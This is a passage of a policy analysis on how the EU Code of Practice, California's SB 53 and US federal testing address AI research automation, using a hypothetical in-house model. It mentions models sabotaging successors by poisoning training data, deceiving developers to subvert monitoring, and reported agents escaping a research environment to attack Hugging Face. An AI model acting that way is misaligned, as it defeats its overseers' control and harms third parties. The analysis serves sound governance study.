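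The Act offers some support for listing it too. Recital 110, which the chairs cite as a basis for the specified risks, describes dangers that international approaches had identified by the time the Act was written. It mentions models that copy themselves or train other models separately from problems of control. The recital does not address the pace of research, and recitals guide the interpretation of a law without creating duties. Still, the chairs could have kept a separate category for models that build other models and remained close to the Act.

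The claim that a later assessment will catch the harm also depends on having enough time for that assessment. Many of the Code's safeguards are tied to calendar time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, an updated report every six months on a company's most capable models, and a review of the company's whole framework at least once a year. If AI research moved at twice its earlier pace, as METR estimated it had at Anthropic, six months would bring as much progress as a year did at the earlier pace. At ten times that pace, six months would bring five years' progress. Some updates are due sooner if a model or its use changes materially, but people would still have to notice the change and do the work.

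Placing research automation under loss of control leaves out this problem, because a company can lose time to prepare without losing control of any model. It also leaves out the possibility that a company uses obedient models to gain a decisive lead over everyone else. Hugging Face was right that automation is a capability rather than a harm, but the chairs could have answered the objection by naming the harm, as their third draft nearly did. They could have named a harm such as dangerous models arriving before anyone has assessed them or built defences.

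### The test case under the Code

If the imagined company had signed the Code and, unlike in the original case, decided to sell its model in the EU, it would first have to complete all four steps. It would find that the model adds little to CBRN or cyber risks, and nothing in the case suggests a risk of manipulation. Loss of control would take more work to assess because, although the model follows instructions, the company would still have to write scenarios in which people lose control of it. The company would also have to test how the model tends to behave, using methods that make it harder for the model to hide its abilities.

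The outcome would depend on how the company had defined its tiers. If one tier was the ability to do most of a company's research, this model would reach it, and research automation would have a threshold. But the Code also lets companies take a model's behaviour into account. The chairs' third draft gave an example of a tier, to illustrate how one might look without endorsing its content, in which a model sabotages future models by poisoning their training data and planting hidden weaknesses. An obedient model would not reach a tier like that, however much research it did.

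The company would also have to look for systemic risks beyond the four, and it would have several reasons to consider acceleration. The Code lists research automation as a source of systemic risk and includes "concentration of power" among its examples of risks to draw on. Under one of its recitals, signatories should also take trends in AI research and development into account. The company would then have to decide whether acceleration met the Act's definition of a systemic risk. It could reasonably conclude that it did, because faster research might endanger public security across Europe, or that it did not, because faster research is not itself a harm and does not spread along the value chain. The company would therefore have to consider acceleration, but not necessarily treat it as a risk to be kept within limits.

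The reporting rules address the automation of AI research more directly. Before selling a model, the company must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". It must outline how the company plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. It must also cover anything about the model's development or use that materially changes the broader systemic risks, such as a new design that makes training much more efficient. These duties apply whether or not the company has classified acceleration as a systemic risk, so the AI Office would learn when AI was doing most of the research, even if the Code set no limit on it.

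### A model that stays in-house

The Code is much weaker in the original test case, where the company keeps the model to itself. A signatory must complete the full four-step process at least before it places a model on the EU market, and the Model Report is due at the same point. A company that never sells the model does not reach that point.

Other parts of the Code apply before a model is sold. Signatories promise to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, including during development, and to continue developing or using it only if the risks are acceptable. They must also protect the weights of unreleased models. The Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models, so a company must guard against a model that tries to copy itself outside the company or sabotage the training of another model. These precautions would be valuable in a company where AI does most of the research.

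It is less clear whether these obligations bind a company whose model will never reach the EU market. Article 55 of the Act mentions risks from development and use, which suggests that they might. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A model that designs the company's next product is arguably essential to that product, but the company could dispute this.

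The chairs had noticed this problem by the third draft, under which signatories did not have to notify the AI Office of models they would not sell in the EU. But they had to "consider notifying" it if they put such a model into significant internal use, or used one solely to develop another model for sale. The second situation is very close to the test case. The chairs left open whether such use would legally count as placing a model on the market. The final Code does not ask signatories even to consider notifying the Office in these situations.

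The AI Office would then probably find out about the in-house model only through its successor. If the company sold the next model in the EU, it would have to explain in the Model Report, in general terms, how it had developed that model and whether other AI systems would help to improve it further. The AI Office could receive that information months after the in-house model had taken over the research, and by then the company might already be using a more capable one. If the company sold nothing in the EU, it would not have to give the AI Office a Model Report.

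## California's SB 53 and US federal testing

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's main AI safety law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53, or SB 53), in September 2025. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. By contrast, a company that never sells its most capable model can stay outside most of the EU Code. SB 53 does not mention AI research automation, so it applies only where automated research could lead to a danger the law names.

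SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut their models down, and hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom then turned to a group of experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended an approach of "trust but verify", though SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification.

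### The definition of catastrophic risk

The law, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things: gives expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon; acts with no meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person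 did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition covers a model that helps someone else with weapons, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts more or less by itself. An attack by a criminal gang that used a model as a skilled assistant and directed it closely would fall outside the cyber part of the definition. The law also excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and the lawful activity of the federal government.

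SB 53's definitions and its rules on frameworks and reports don't mention AI that does AI research or improves itself. The law's opening findings refer to AI research only as a field whose progress lawmakers need to follow. The dangers listed in the findings are hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

On one reading, the definition would still cover research automation. It applies when a company's use of "a frontier model" contributes to an incident involving "a frontier model", and it does not require the two to be the same model. If a company used one model to design another, and the second helped someone release a pathogen that killed people, the use of the first arguably contributed to the deaths. The company could reply that nobody can foresee a particular attack with a model that does not exist yet. Faster research that does not lead to a weapon, a crime or a model's escape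 is outside the definition on any reading.

### From capabilities to incidents

Earlier drafts of the definition did not include research automation either. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, describes a bill that tied catastrophic risk to a separate list of four "dangerous capabilities": expert-level help with CBRN weapons, conducting or assisting in a cyberattack, committing serious crimes with limited human intervention, and evading control. The threshold was 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the harm could come from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident.

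According to a second analysis under the same title, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a hearing on 11 September, amendments had merged the list into the definition of catastrophic risk as one of several changes meant to satisfy opponents. Halving the casualty figure broadened the definition, but most of the other changes narrowed it. Assisting in a cyberattack no longer counted, and a long course of conduct counted only if it ended in one incident.

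The new structure also made research automation harder to add later, because it lists things a model does during a disaster rather than capabilities. The ability to do most of a company's AI research would have fitted easily on a list of capabilities, next to the ability to evade control.

The committee's staff wrote in their background notes that a sufficiently advanced AI could be given the task of creating its own successor, and added that some experts doubt such systems are near or even attainable. But the staff took their risk categories from the first International AI Safety Report, which had no section on research automation.

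### Internal use

SB 53 covers research automation mainly through its rules on internal use. Every large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews those thresholds and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The framework must also describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the people and systems overseeing it.

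Companies must then send summaries of any such assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and give to OES in writing.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, calls the law's concern with losing control of internally used models a "vague but nonetheless clear nod" to one kind of risk from research automation. His essay, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, appeared in Hyperdimensional in early 2026. Like the EU Code, the law addresses research automation most clearly through loss of control, and it does not cover the speed of research separately.

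The July version of the bill would have required companies to publish their internal-use assessments. The September amendments made them confidential, and the final law exempts them from California's public records act. Business groups still objected. They told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that quarterly reports were unnecessary and that criminals or foreign governments might steal them from OES. The worry about theft is reasonable, since an honest summary might describe abilities that nobody outside the company knows about. But secrecy prevents independent researchers from checking whether the assessments are any good.

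A larger weakness is that the law requires a company to send summaries only of assessments it has made. If the company decides that research automation is not a catastrophic risk and never assesses it, it has no summary to send.

### Incidents and deception

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to OES within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Three kinds of incident count only after harm has occurred: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk.

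A company must report a model that deceives it in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A model that secretly planted flaws in its successor and hid them from its monitors would probably qualify. Honest research on a successor would not require a report under this rule, however fast the model worked.

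In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have stayed inside a research environment reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported the state's position that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The July 2025 version of the bill might have covered it, because that version counted loss of control that damaged people's money or property, not only loss of control that caused injury. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it.

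### Two companies' frameworks

SB 53 lets companies choose their own thresholds, as the Seoul commitments did, but requires them to follow what they publish. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. Whether a company's limits on research automation are enforceable therefore depends on which document contains them.

OpenAI had been publishing its safety policy voluntarily for more than two years when SB 53 took effect. Ball points out that the law made the policy an obligation. Since OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a category for AI self-improvement, the state could in principle fine the company for ignoring its own threshold. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 that covered CBRN threats, cyber offence, sabotage by AI models and loss of control. Its thresholds for AI research stayed in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which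 it kept voluntary.

Anthropic's research thresholds are more precise than OpenAI's, but breaking a voluntary policy does not by itself violate SB 53. The law would still forbid Anthropic from making a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI could also change its arrangement, since a company may rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

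### The test case in California

Suppose the imagined company is big enough to count as a large developer and trained its in-house model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The public would see its framework, including its general approach to internal use, but no transparency report on the model, because that report is due only when a company makes a model available to others.

OES would receive summaries of the company's internal-use assessments. The framework has to deal with models that circumvent oversight, so the company would probably have assessed loss of control. It could honestly report a low risk because the model follows people's instructions. The summary might mention how much of the research the model does, but the law would not require this. The company also would not have to tell anyone how far the model had sped up its research, how much computing power the model's experiments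 used, or when it expected a more capable successor. AI taking over most of the research would not count as an incident under the law.

An employee could try to warn the state. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to address the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee worried only about the speed of research would need to explain how that speed might lead to one of the listed incidents.

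The model's successor could also fall outside the law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that as training becomes more efficient, a model may need less computing power to be capable of catastrophic harm. A model that is good at AI research might find ways to make training more efficient, and the company could then train a more dangerous successor with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the law's threshold for a frontier model. From 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, but only the legislature can make them.

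### Whether disclosure is enough

Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from July 2025, presents disclosure as the working group's recommendation. The committee's analysis supports this with the group's comparison to the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. AI companies likewise know more about their models than anyone else. Anthropic, which backed the bill, wrote that without a legal minimum, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete.

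*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the law as a way to gather evidence. Singer and colleagues argue that governments that regulate AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed, so it makes sense to start by requiring information. Co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar also co-led the governor's working group, so the paper is partly a defence of his own design. Even so, Singer and colleagues accept that California still has to respond to the challenges of possible recursive self-improvement.

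Critics argue that the state cannot tell whether the information is true. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement in September. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) says that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill.

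The lack of verification soon became a problem in a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said that its researchers had used early versions to monitor and debug the model's own training. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported that, within a day of the release, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53, and that OpenAI denied it. Ball took no side because he was advising on a report about the law. He complained that no trusted body existed to settle the matter, so people argued about it online.

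Ball compares the law to requiring Walmart to publish its income in a world without auditors. He doesn't want the state to write detailed safety standards because he expects it would do so badly. He thinks legislators were probably right to drop an audit requirement that left unclear who would do the audits. He would rather have private organisations check that companies keep their promises. He discloses that he advises one such organisation and holds a small stake in an AI insurance start-up.

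His argument is especially strong for research automation. Outsiders can test a released model to check a company's account of weapons and cyber offence risks, but they cannot check its account of research automation this way. Disclosure about research automation is therefore more useful, but also harder to trust. By September 2026, Newsom had already signed new legislation on independent audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

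### The suit against OpenAI and a proposed limit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Unfair competition law covers business practices that break other laws, so the state could still use SB 53 to support its case. But the older laws probably suit the case better, because the state had already decided that SB 53 did not require the attack to be reported.

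The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own policies, and states that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public material and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If he is right, even an attorney general with subpoenas can struggle to learn what happens inside an AI company, which is a reason to doubt that quarterly summaries written by the companies themselves will reveal much. The complaint mentions recursive self-improvement as a reason why safeguards are essential, though the main harm it describes is a cyberattack.

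Three weeks later Bonta backed a bill that would regulate research automation directly. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill by Bonta and Senator Josh Becker would limit the share of their computing power that the five fastest-moving companies could use for recursive self-improvement. OES would adjust the limits every quarter, and independent verifiers would check monthly safety reports.

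If the imagined company were one of the five, the bill would affect it far more than SB 53 does, whether or not anyone could link its model to a weapon or a cyberattack. The effect would depend largely on how the state distinguished self-improvement from ordinary research, because nearly every experiment at a company where AI does most of the research could count as both.

### Federal testing

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard if it is at least as strict as the state's. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that the law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's contract with the federal government, and that Congress could override it altogether.

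A federal plan for testing research automation predates SB 53. President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI told the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, behave maliciously on its own, or automate the development and deployment of other models with these capabilities.

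The memorandum thus called for testing of research automation, but only where it might produce another dangerous model. This limit avoids the objection that faster research is not itself a harm, because it specifies the harm that could result. The memorandum still gave more attention to weapons and cyber risks. It directed the National Security Agency to develop classified tests for cyber threats and the Department of Energy to develop similar tests for nuclear and radiological risks.

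The model in the test case would have been an obvious candidate for the institute's tests because it might well be able to build a successor with dangerous weapons or cyber abilities. But the tests were voluntary, and the memorandum timed them to a public release, which this company has not planned.
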